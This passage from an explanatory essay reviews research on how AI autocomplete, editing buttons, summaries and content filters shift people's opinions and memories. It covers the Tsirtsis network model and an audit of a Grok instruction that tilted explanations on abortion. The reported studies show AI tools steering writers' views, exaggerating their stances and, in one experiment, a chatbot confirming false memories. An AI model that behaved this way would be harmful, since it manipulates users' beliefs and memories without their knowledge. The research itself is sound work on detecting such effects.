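Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". That is true of close elections, but it doesn't follow that autocomplete could flip one. The shift in opinion would have to last until polling day, and the experiments measured it only in the short term. It would also have to carry over from essays about fracking to votes for candidates.

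### Why writing might change the writer's mind

The assistant may have swayed people partly by giving them good arguments. If it reminds Ana that delivery vans could still use the closed street, she has learned something relevant and could reasonably soften her objection. But arguments can't be the whole explanation, because people who read a list of them moved less. Jakesch and colleagues also found the slant in people's first sentences, whereas accumulating arguments should produce a gradual drift. Still, the list may have had less effect partly because it is easier to skim than a suggestion that appears in the middle of one's own sentence.

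People may also have deferred to the assistant as an authority. Most of Jakesch's participants thought it knowledgeable, and even among those whose views it opposed, only 15% said it lacked expertise. But participants' written comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

The remaining explanations concern the act of writing. Psychologists have known for decades that people who write in favour of a position tend to move towards it, but they disagree about why. Williams-Ceci mentioned several theories to Dolan. According to cognitive dissonance theory, the clash between Ana's post and her beliefs would make her uncomfortable, so she would adjust her beliefs to fit the post. According to self-perception theory, she works out what she thinks by looking at what she wrote, as an onlooker would. In a third theory, biased scanning, writing the post makes her think mostly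 of points on one side, so she remembers those when somebody asks her opinion.

About 30% of participants in the testing experiment accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too. Dissonance and self-perception both require Ana to have written something slanted, so they can explain this shift only if these participants put the assistant's points into their own words, which is quite possible. Biased scanning explains the shift easily, since reading a suggestion brings its point to mind. But by that reasoning, the list should have shifted attitudes just as much, and it didn't. Williams-Ceci acknowledged that she had not designed the experiments to identify the cause, and there may be more than one.

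### Why warnings didn't help

In the second experiment, the team warned some participants of the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The result surprised the team because both kinds of warning have protected people against misinformation.

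The difference may lie in what a warning prompts people to look for. Science News compares one of the team's warnings to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Somebody who takes that notice seriously will check for false statements. But the line about the Eighth Amendment is a standard argument in the debate, and checking it wouldn't reveal that the assistant never argues for the other side. If writing is what changes people's minds, a warning afterwards is also less likely to work, because they have already written the essay.

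The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from warnings, because it divided 1,097 people among four topics and several conditions. A warning did help in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). The warning told people that language models may have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. One version also named the answer that the AI had been told to argue for. Warnings about motives may work better than warnings about mistakes, or people may find it easier to resist an AI that is trying to persuade them than one that is finishing their sentences. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the suggestions while people are writing.

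### Edits that are meant to keep the meaning

Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in those experiments, but an editing button like Ana's is supposed to leave her opinion unchanged. LinkedIn offered such a button for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, checked whether such edits preserve opinions. They took tweets and single-sentence arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics, and had nine language models polish the tweets and turn the arguments into posts. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. They then used classifiers, programs trained on texts labelled for or against, to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit.

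The models' edits leaned in consistent directions, whereas random errors would have roughly cancelled out. Gemma, a small model from Google, made tweets more favourable to their subject on every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. This was true even though the main analysis excluded edits that moved a post to the opposite side, on the assumption that the writer would reject them. Models from other companies mostly leaned the same way, so users could not expect to avoid the slant by switching to a rival product.

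Gemma's edits made tweets about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump more favourable, so the slant doesn't look simply party-political. Part of the effect may be a general tendency to make text sound more positive. But when the researchers asked each model directly for its opinion on a topic, the answers correlated moderately (0.41) with the slant of its edits, which suggests that the models' opinions also affect their edits. Atheism was again an exception, as the models spoke well of it when asked but made posts less favourable to it when editing. Asking a chatbot for its views is therefore an unreliable way to predict how it will change the views in other people's posts.

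Readers might not notice the differences that classifiers detect. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human readers instead in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. A language model produced a version of each paragraph from the writer's text, a list of their reasons, or just a number showing how strongly they agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI versions, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

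About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and slightly less angry. These changes shrank but did not disappear when the model had the writer's full text to work from.

Most writers said they would not want AI to make their views look more extreme. In a second study, a pop-up warned some writers that it tends to do this, but they accepted its text as often as before. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position also had no significant effect. The researchers had more success when they generated several versions and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers chose the AI's version 49% of the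 time instead of 59%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so removing the exaggeration also removed some of what the writers liked.

These edits can make writing more persuasive. When Röttger and colleagues showed the paragraphs to nearly 8,000 new readers, the AI versions moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the versions people had written. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot, but there was no detectable advantage where it had changed them little.

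Röttger and colleagues take this pattern to mean that the distortion itself persuades. But they also found that AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the "high distortion" comparisons probably compared the AI's text with the worst human writing. The AI's text would be more persuasive in those comparisons even if exaggeration played no part.

### How a small slant could spread

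A slant of a few points in one post hardly matters. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked what would happen if the same software edited posts across a whole network, where people read edited posts and then write their own. They adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread, which researchers have tested on small groups and real-world data.

In the model, each person i has an opinion xᵢ(t) at step t, a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, everyone updates their opinion like this:

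xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · yⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(0) is the person's starting opinion, and λᵢ (lambda) is their stubbornness, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight they keep giving to that opinion. The rest of the weight goes to other people. Wᵢⱼ is the share of that influence that comes from person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The symbol Σⱼ means adding up over everybody who influences them. The term yⱼ(t) is the opinion that person j appears to hold after the software edits their post. Without editing, it would equal j's real opinion, xⱼ(t).

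The simplest version of the model treats an edit as a blend of the writer's opinion and a fixed one:

y = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

The number m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the writer's opinion the edit keeps. The AI's neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion that the edit leaves unchanged. In effect, everyone gains an invisible neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

Suppose that m is 0.9, ν is 0.8 and the average opinion about closing Ana's high street is 0.5. After a single round of editing, the average post expresses an opinion of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, so the one-off bias is 0.03.

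The size of the shift depends on how stubborn people are. If λ is 0.1 for everyone, the average opinion after one step is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.53, or 0.527. People then write their next posts from this new average, the software pushes those posts towards 0.8 as well, and the average after the second step is about 0.549. The further people drift from their starting opinions, the more strongly those opinions pull them back, and eventually this pull balances the software's push.

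Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out where. Their result holds if everybody is equally stubborn and everybody has the same total influence on others, as in a network of friends who influence each other equally. The final shift in average opinion is then the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.1 and m at 0.9, this is 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.7, so a bias of 0.03 becomes a shift of about 0.14. With λ at 0.6, it is 0.4 / 0.64, or about 0.6, and the shift is about 0.02, less than the effect of a single edit. When m is 0.9, the network amplifies the bias if λ is below about 0.47 and dampens it if λ is higher. As λ approaches zero, the average opinion approaches 0.8, the AI's neutral point.

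The team also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They replaced the simple blend with the edits they had measured from Gemma, and gave only some users the software. In the setting with the greatest amplification, the average opinion on abortion shifted by 8.9 times the one-off bias. The effect was strongest where opinion was almost evenly split and the software favoured the smaller side.

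The figure of 8.9 comes from a simulation. The network and the edits were real, but the researchers chose the numbers for users' opinions and stubbornness. The result depends heavily on λ, which they didn't measure for users of any platform and which probably varies with the question. In Gauthier's experiment on X, seven weeks of the algorithm shifted people's views of current events but not their party loyalty, as one would expect if people are much more stubborn about their party.

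Röttger's findings raise a doubt about the simple formula. With m below 1, editing pulls everybody towards the same point, so it makes some strong opinions look milder, but Röttger's readers found that AI made writers look more extreme on average. The simulations use measured edits, which avoids this problem and makes them the better guide to direction, if not to size. The model may also understate the effect in one respect. In the model, editing Ana's post changes only what other people think she believes, whereas the autocomplete experiments suggest that her own opinion may move as well.

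### One line in Grok's instructions

Software can also reword a message for the person reading it. X has an "Explain this post" button that gives readers background on a post from Grok. X has published the instructions it gives Grok for this task, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run them on posts of their choice.

The researchers used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and asked Grok to explain each one five times. Every explanation contained three factual claims, and another language model sorted all 1,170 claims into pro-choice, pro-life and neutral. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of those about pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice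 ones, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38.

The instructions include four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed them one at a time to see which mattered. The guideline to stick to context and backstory made the claims more neutral. The slant came from the third guideline, which begins "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions.) Adding it to the other three increased the number of pro-life claims and reduced the number of pro-choice and neutral ones. Without it, Grok had no statistically significant bias.

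X uses the same instructions for posts on every subject, so they were not an order to favour one side on abortion. An operator can tilt the explanations on a particular subject without intending to, and perhaps without knowing it. Tsirtsis and colleagues think European law would do little to prevent this. Their audit also shows how much outsiders can learn when a company publishes its instructions. It took a count of a thousand claims to reveal the pattern, which no single explanation would have shown. Auditors could learn much less from X's feed-ranking code, because the company withheld the model and the weights.

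The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject. The researchers queried Grok through the developer interface of xAI, Grok's maker, instead of the button on X, and they didn't test whether the explanations changed any reader's mind.

### Summaries of what other people wrote

Ben reads a two-sentence summary of forty comments and has to guess how his neighbours feel. In *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026), 144 people read simulated discussion threads with AI summaries that either described the arguments in words or gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages made people conform more to the majority. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the experiment, points out that the written summaries misled readers into thinking that polarised threads were balanced. A summary such as "Some residents worry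 about trade, while others welcome cleaner air" is accurate whether the thread was friendly or hostile, and whether the commenters split 20 to 20 or 35 to 5.

Summaries can also change opinions about the subject itself. In an experiment reported in Spiro's *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on four debated topics. Some pages had an AI summary at the top that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. People who saw a summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its side. The effect varied with how familiar people were with the topic and how much they trusted AI.

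Those summaries were slanted by design, but Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, also tested summaries written without any instruction to persuade. According to *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), a press release about the work, 1,912 people read about two episodes in American history, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others read summaries from Wikipedia. Daniel Karell, the senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the chatbot's version could influence opinions even when its facts were accurate and nobody had told it to persuade. He calls the effects modest, but thinks they could compound for people who often use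 chatbots to look things up. That is plausible if the slant is similar across subjects, which an experiment on two historical events can't establish.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a customer review than after reading the review itself. The summaries made the reviews sound more positive, much as Gemma did with tweets.

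Wang and colleagues studied how people respond when they see both an AI summary of a product's reviews and some of the reviews themselves. They showed 278 Americans the Amazon listings for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how they felt about each one and whether they would buy it for a friend. Participants then saw either the summary or the reviews, answered again, saw the other and answered a third time. Some summaries were favourable and others unfavourable. The researchers made the unfavourable ones by reversing the key words in real summaries, so that a fast autofocus became a slow one.

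Whatever people saw first influenced them most. Reviews were about equally powerful in either position and could overturn an impression from a summary. Summaries worked best when they came first and could not overturn an impression from reviews. A shop that prints the summary above the reviews therefore gives it more influence than one that prints it below. Unfavourable summaries also moved people more than favourable ones. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their answers more.

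Most summaries cover more text than people would ever have read, and some may be fairer than the original. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that the summaries reduced negative feeling as well as bias. The same softening of tone that hides a quarrel among Ben's neighbours could take the spin out of a partisan article. Whether it helps the reader depends on whether the emotion in the original was informative.

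### Changing what people remember

Rewording can affect memories as well as opinions. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested this on people who watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions about it, some of which contained false details. In one exchange, a chatbot implied that the robbers had arrived by car, and when the witness agreed, it said the answer was correct.

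People interviewed by the chatbot formed nearly three times as many false memories as a control group, and about 1.7 times as many as people who answered similar misleading questions in a written survey. A week later, 36.8% of the chatbot group's responses were still false memories. Misleading questions were creating false memories long before AI, and they did so in the survey group too. But the chatbot also replied to each answer, and its replies confirmed the mistakes.

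This interview contained deliberate falsehoods, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary summary would distort a memory. But it shows that the effects of AI-generated wording can last at least a week, which the autocomplete experiments did not test. A false detail may also be harder to reverse than a shift in opinion, because people have no reason to reconsider something they think they saw.

### Rewording for courtesy

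Ana's button was meant to make her post friendlier, and there is evidence that this kind of rewording can help. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, a language model suggested more courteous phrasings to one person before they sent a message. That person could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original. These conversations were better and less divisive, but people's views on gun policy didn't change.

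This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any AI rewording shifts people's opinions. The most likely reason for the difference is that Argyle's suggestions changed a message's tone but not its argument, while the assistants in the autocomplete experiments supplied arguments, all for the same side. Argyle's model also helped people on both sides, so any extra persuasiveness it gave them would have tended to cancel out. A general slant like the one Tsirtsis found would not cancel out, but it might be too small to detect after a single conversation.

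AI can supply arguments without taking a side. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that widened the range of arguments in discussions, even when participants knew it was an AI. An autocomplete tool could do the same for Ana by suggesting the strongest argument against whatever she had just typed. She might find it irritating and turn it off, just as Röttger's writers became less keen on AI drafts that stuck more closely to their views.

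## How a filter meant to protect people can make persuasion stronger

Ana can turn off a writing tool that annoys her. Ben's problem is harder because he can't check every claim he comes across about the high street. He may well want software that screens out the manipulative ones, and several writers on AI risk think most people will eventually need such software.

### The case for protective filters

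Kokotajlo's essay quotes a writer called Benquo, who suggested that many people already live in the world Wei Dai imagined, where anyone can obtain a convincing argument for any conclusion. For such people, taking arguments at face value is a "security vulnerability". Benquo thought that without "trusted filters" they would dismiss sophisticated arguments without considering them and go by whether the speaker seemed friendly. If that is right, a good filter would make people more open to argument, because listening would be safer.

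In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested building systems that can distinguish manipulative content from useful information on a large scale, and letting individuals use them to filter what they read. She also suggested banning manipulative systems, attaching disclaimers to them, and giving people ways to verify that they are talking to a human.

Barnes also saw how such protection could go wrong. Systems trained on customers' ratings tend to tell customers what they want to hear. Even a careful attempt to make AI truthful could lock in people's existing biases and assumptions. And if people feared manipulation by other people's AI, they would have a reason to let in only content that matched their own ideology.

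She described how an assistant might come to filter most of what a person reads. It answers everyday questions correctly, and users can check those answers, so they start to rely on it for questions they can't check. Eventually they read the news only in the assistant's personalised summaries. Ben is already partway there, with his two-sentence summaries and his chatbot.

### How well chatbots screen out propaganda

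In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested how well current products do this job (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each. One question asked neutrally whether the event had happened. The other assumed it had, for instance by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and compared the answers with results from four search engines.

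The chatbots debunked the stories roughly three-quarters of the time. They also let a story go unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though the test was easier on search engines. A page of search results passed if it contained one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked the stories more than half the time, but they left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries did well, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links.

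The testers graded answers, so the results don't show what readers would have believed. For example, Meta's chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted that as a failure, but a reader who got that far might not have believed the story.

Chatbots have done worse in other tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four leading chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The gap is partly due to different standards, since NPR judged only whether an answer got the main point right, while Forum AI could fail an answer for a poor choice of sources alone.

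Giving chatbots access to the web has helped and hurt, because they can look up propaganda as well as fact-checks. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots spread false information at twice the rate of a year earlier. Over that year, their makers had connected them to the web and made them decline fewer questions. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed.

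A filter also imposes the restrictions of whoever built it. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

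### Correct arguments and persuasive ones

NewsGuard's tests use claims that can be checked, such as the claim that Ukraine bombed the monastery, and NewsGuard already had the answer. A commenter replying to Kokotajlo argued that defences of this kind won't be enough in the long run, because a filter would have to separate correct arguments from merely persuasive ones. Building one would first require solving "metaphilosophy", which roughly means understanding what makes reasoning about philosophical questions good or bad. The only alternative the commenter could see was to retreat into a bubble of trusted people and AIs and block out everyone else. Wei Dai has likewise written that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy.

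Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run, but he thought nearer obstacles had to be overcome first. He had some hope for "debate", a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, but he wasn't confident it would work.

The objection is weaker against a filter that removes only false statements of fact, which current chatbots can do well enough to be useful. But much persuasion contains no false statements, and the autocomplete assistant's line about the Eighth Amendment would have passed such a filter. An operator who wants to screen out one-sided arguments has to decide which arguments users should see, or rely on rough signs of manipulation such as an angry tone or a disreputable source. Those signs may be more common on one side of a dispute than on the other.

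Even a filter that rarely makes a mistake could make some messages more persuasive by changing how people read whatever gets through.

### When passing the filter counts as endorsement

Imagine that Ben's network puts warnings on headlines that fact-checkers have found to be false. A headline about the street closure appears without one. The checkers may have approved it, or they may never have looked at it. If Ben thinks they might have checked it, the missing warning should make him trust the headline a little more. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this effect and showed that it follows from ordinary rules of probability.

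Their model has three ingredients. Let p be the probability that Ben gave the headline before he noticed whether it had a warning, c the chance that fact-checkers examined it, and e the chance that they get a headline wrong when they examine it. A true headline escapes a warning unless the checkers examine it and make a mistake, so its chance of escaping is 1 − ce. A false headline escapes unless they examine it and get it right, so its chance is 1 − c(1 − e). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives Ben's new belief:

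p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

This is higher than p as long as the checkers are right more often than wrong. If Ben starts at 50%, thinks the checkers examine half of all headlines and expects them to err one time in ten, a missing warning raises his belief to about 63%. If he thinks they examine only a tenth of headlines, his belief rises to just 52%.

Ben's reasoning is sensible, because headlines without warnings really are more likely to be true. If he has an accurate idea of how much the checkers examine, warnings will lower his average belief in false headlines, since the large drop for those with warnings outweighs the small rise for the others. But warnings can raise that average if he overestimates how much the checkers examine. If he thinks they examine half of all headlines when they actually examine a tenth, his average belief in false headlines rises from 50%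 to about 59%.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the prediction on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw Facebook's tag at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by 0.032 and raised that of untagged headlines, both true and false, by 0.011.

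In a second experiment, researchers replaced the small tag with the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines were stamped, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, the figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones.

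At that rate, stamps would increase the overall sharing of false headlines if they covered fewer than about a third of them. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that unstamped headlines benefit as much when stamps are rare as when they are common. People who rarely see a stamp have less reason to think anyone is checking. Pennycook and colleagues had told participants that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, far more than checkers could manage on a real network.

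The experiment also supported the proposed explanation. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% said they thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines, so a missing stamp suggested that nobody had checked the headline. Only 16.0% of that group thought the unstamped headlines had passed, and willingness to share unstamped false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the figure without any stamps.

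Later results are mixed. Another test of Facebook's "Disputed" tag, and of a blunter "Rated false" tag, found that neither changed how accurate people thought untagged headlines were. Labels on AI-generated images do seem to make people slightly more likely to believe unlabelled images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed twelve posts to 877 German Instagram users and asked whether each pictured event had really happened. Six of the images were generated or altered with AI, and two of the three groups saw labels on three of those six. The labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by 0.057. Most of that increase seems to have been for genuine photographs, where more belief was warranted, but the sample was too small to be sure.

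*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two much larger experiments, with 11,044 people in all, in which labelling some AI images also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. This can mislead people even if every label is correct, because a false claim can come with a real photograph. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images.

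None of this is a reason to give up warnings. Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, and their main result is the paper's title, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. But those experiments labelled a high proportion of the false posts, which few platforms could do.

These studies all concern visible labels, but a filter that hides posts may leave no trace. Most of the people whose feeds Piccardi rearranged noticed nothing. Ben can't take anything as having passed a filter he doesn't know exists, so the effect requires one he knows about and trusts, which is what Benquo and Barnes had in mind. If Ben believes that his filter examines everything and errs one time in ten, the same formula raises a 50% belief to 90%. That confidence is reasonable if he is right about the filter, but it also makes getting past the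 filter very valuable to a persuader.

### Losing the cues that put readers on guard

Some protective software rewords messages instead of hiding them, for example by taking out insults or hype. This may remove the signs readers use to recognise an attempt to persuade them.

The standard account of those signs is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. They argued that people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use. A customer has to recognise a salesman's compliment as a tactic before he hears it differently. He may then discount it, look for the motive behind it, or play along because he wants the coat anyway.

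In an experiment published in 2016, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 readers a labelled advertisement that looked like a news article. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as an advertisement, and those who did thought less of it than the others did. This fits the model, although people who spot advertisements may be more sceptical to begin with.

Removing the signs that an AI wrote a message probably wouldn't make it much more persuasive, because telling people that an AI wrote it doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI or a human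 expert had written the message made no difference, even though most of them believed the label.

AI labels do affect whether people believe statements of fact. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an AI label on an article. Those who saw the label thought the article less accurate, but the label had little other effect. In the larger image-labelling experiments, labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. The difference from the policy messages makes sense, because Ben can weigh an argument about student athletes without trusting whoever wrote it, but if somebody tells him that a protest took place yesterday, he has little to go on except the source.

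A label can even make false information more believable. The Debrief reports a study in which more than 400 people judged science posts on social media. Labelling a post as AI-generated made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If some readers think of machines as impartial, that might explain why misinformation gained credibility, but not why correct information lost it. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

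A persuader's intentions may matter to readers, and the label "AI-generated" doesn't describe them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI images, cites earlier research in which people took "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. The short warning that protected people against a persuasive AI was also about motives. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that "Misleading" reduced belief no more than "AI-generated" did, perhaps because their participants treated any label as a general call for caution.

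There is little direct evidence on what happens when software removes the cues. Argyle's courteous rewording did not change views on gun policy, and Röttger's AI-written paragraphs differed from the human ones in too many ways to show whether their less angry tone made them more persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to change a message's tone without changing its arguments, then measure both readers' suspicion and their opinions.

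### Weak opposing arguments as a vaccine

A filter could also strengthen Ben's existing opinion by letting through only weak arguments against it. Psychologists call this effect inoculation, and the evidence for it goes back to William McGuire's experiments in the early 1960s.

McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anybody around him disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought these would be easy to overturn because people had never had to defend them, just as an animal raised in a germ-free room has little resistance to disease. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis gave students either arguments for a belief of this kind or some arguments against it, along with refutations. Two days later the students read an essay attacking the belief.

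They then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. Beliefs that had not been attacked averaged about 12.6. An attack with no prior defence lowered the average to 6.6. Supporting arguments hardly helped, leaving the average at 7.4, but the refuted objections kept it at 10.3.

A companion experiment tested whether the students had only memorised answers to particular objections. The refutations protected a belief almost as well when the later attack used entirely different arguments. McGuire concluded that the weak attack had shown people their belief was vulnerable, which prompted them to think of their own defences. If so, hearing a few weak objections could make Ben harder to persuade with a strong one he hasn't yet heard.

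The protection doesn't depend on the belief being true. One of the undisputed beliefs McGuire used in his experiments was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people.

Inoculation works especially well for toothbrushing because few people have ever heard arguments against it. The effect is smaller on more ordinary subjects, but still clear. In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined several decades of experiments and found that inoculated people resisted a later attack on their beliefs better than people without a defence, by 0.43 standard deviations. That is several times the effect of seven weeks of X's algorithm, though most of the studies were short and controlled.

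Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the method on climate change in 2017. Telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. When they also read about a petition that supposedly showed thousands of scientists dissenting, the gain disappeared. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain. Adding a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

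More recent work, often called prebunking, mostly teaches people to recognise tactics such as scapegoating and false choices, whichever side uses them. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos of this kind as YouTube advertisements. On a single question asked within a day, viewers were about 5% better at identifying the tactic than people who hadn't seen the video. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with prebunking games and concluded that the games mainly made players more inclined to call any headline false, including true ones. The review *Countering Misinformation* groups inoculation with lessons in critical thinking and media literacy, and describes research on misinformation as still "in its infancy".

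The protection also fades without reminders. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, most of the benefit of one such game was gone after two months, but it lasted at least three months among people who took regular follow-up tests, which probably refreshed their memory. A filter would provide reminders too, because Ben would see another weak objection whenever he opened the thread.

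McGuire gave students the refutations, though, whereas Ben would have to come up with his own. It also matters how strong he thinks the objections are. In 2002 Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty found that people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original view, but only if they believed the message was strong. If Ben can see that he is getting rubbish, his confidence may not grow at all. If he trusts his filter to keep whatever is worth reading, he is more likely to mistake the rubbish for his opponents' best case.

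### Ben's filter

Suppose Ben turns on a filter advertised as removing manipulation from local discussions. It scores each comment's hostility from 0 to 1, leaves comments below 0.3 alone, softens those between 0.3 and 0.7, and hides the rest. The rule is the same for everybody, and the operator has no opinion about high streets.

Forty people have commented on the closure, twenty on each side. On each side, eight comments make a strong argument and twelve make a weak one. The supporters are fairly relaxed because the council agrees with them, and none of their comments scores above 0.5. The eight strong arguments against the closure come from shopkeepers who have worked out how much trade they would lose. They are furious, and all eight of their comments score above 0.7.

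The filter softens the supporters' sarcasm and lets through all eight of their strong arguments. It hides the shopkeepers' comments, so the case against the closure now consists of twelve others, such as one saying that there have always been cars on the high street.

Ben trusts the filter, so he assumes that what remains is a fair sample of honest opinion. The supporters no longer sound like campaigners. He answers the twelve objections in his head with little trouble and decides that the opponents have no case. When a shopkeeper shows him her accounts a week later, he is inclined to think he has already heard the other side.

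None of the experiments described above tested a filter like this one. The claim that it would strengthen persuasion in all three ways at once is inferred from separate findings, some better supported than others. Inoculation has the best evidence, although no inoculation study left people to refute weak arguments that a filter had selected. The implied truth effect is real in some settings but usually small. The effect of removing suspicious cues is mostly conjecture.

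The effects may not accumulate, either. Twelve weak objections might make Ben wonder whether stronger ones were left out. The biggest influence on him may simply be that he has read eight strong arguments for the closure and no strong ones against it. A slanted newspaper could have the same effect without relying on anyone's trust in a filter.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. One group would read the filtered thread and know about the filter, while a second would read the same comments but believe they were the whole discussion. Any difference between the two would come from trust in the filter. A third group would read the supporters' original wording, to show whether the softening mattered. A fourth would read only the supporters' comments, to show whether reading weak objections had a different effect from reading none. Everyone would then read the shopkeeper's argument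 at full strength, as McGuire's students read the attack on toothbrushing, and say how much it had changed their minds.

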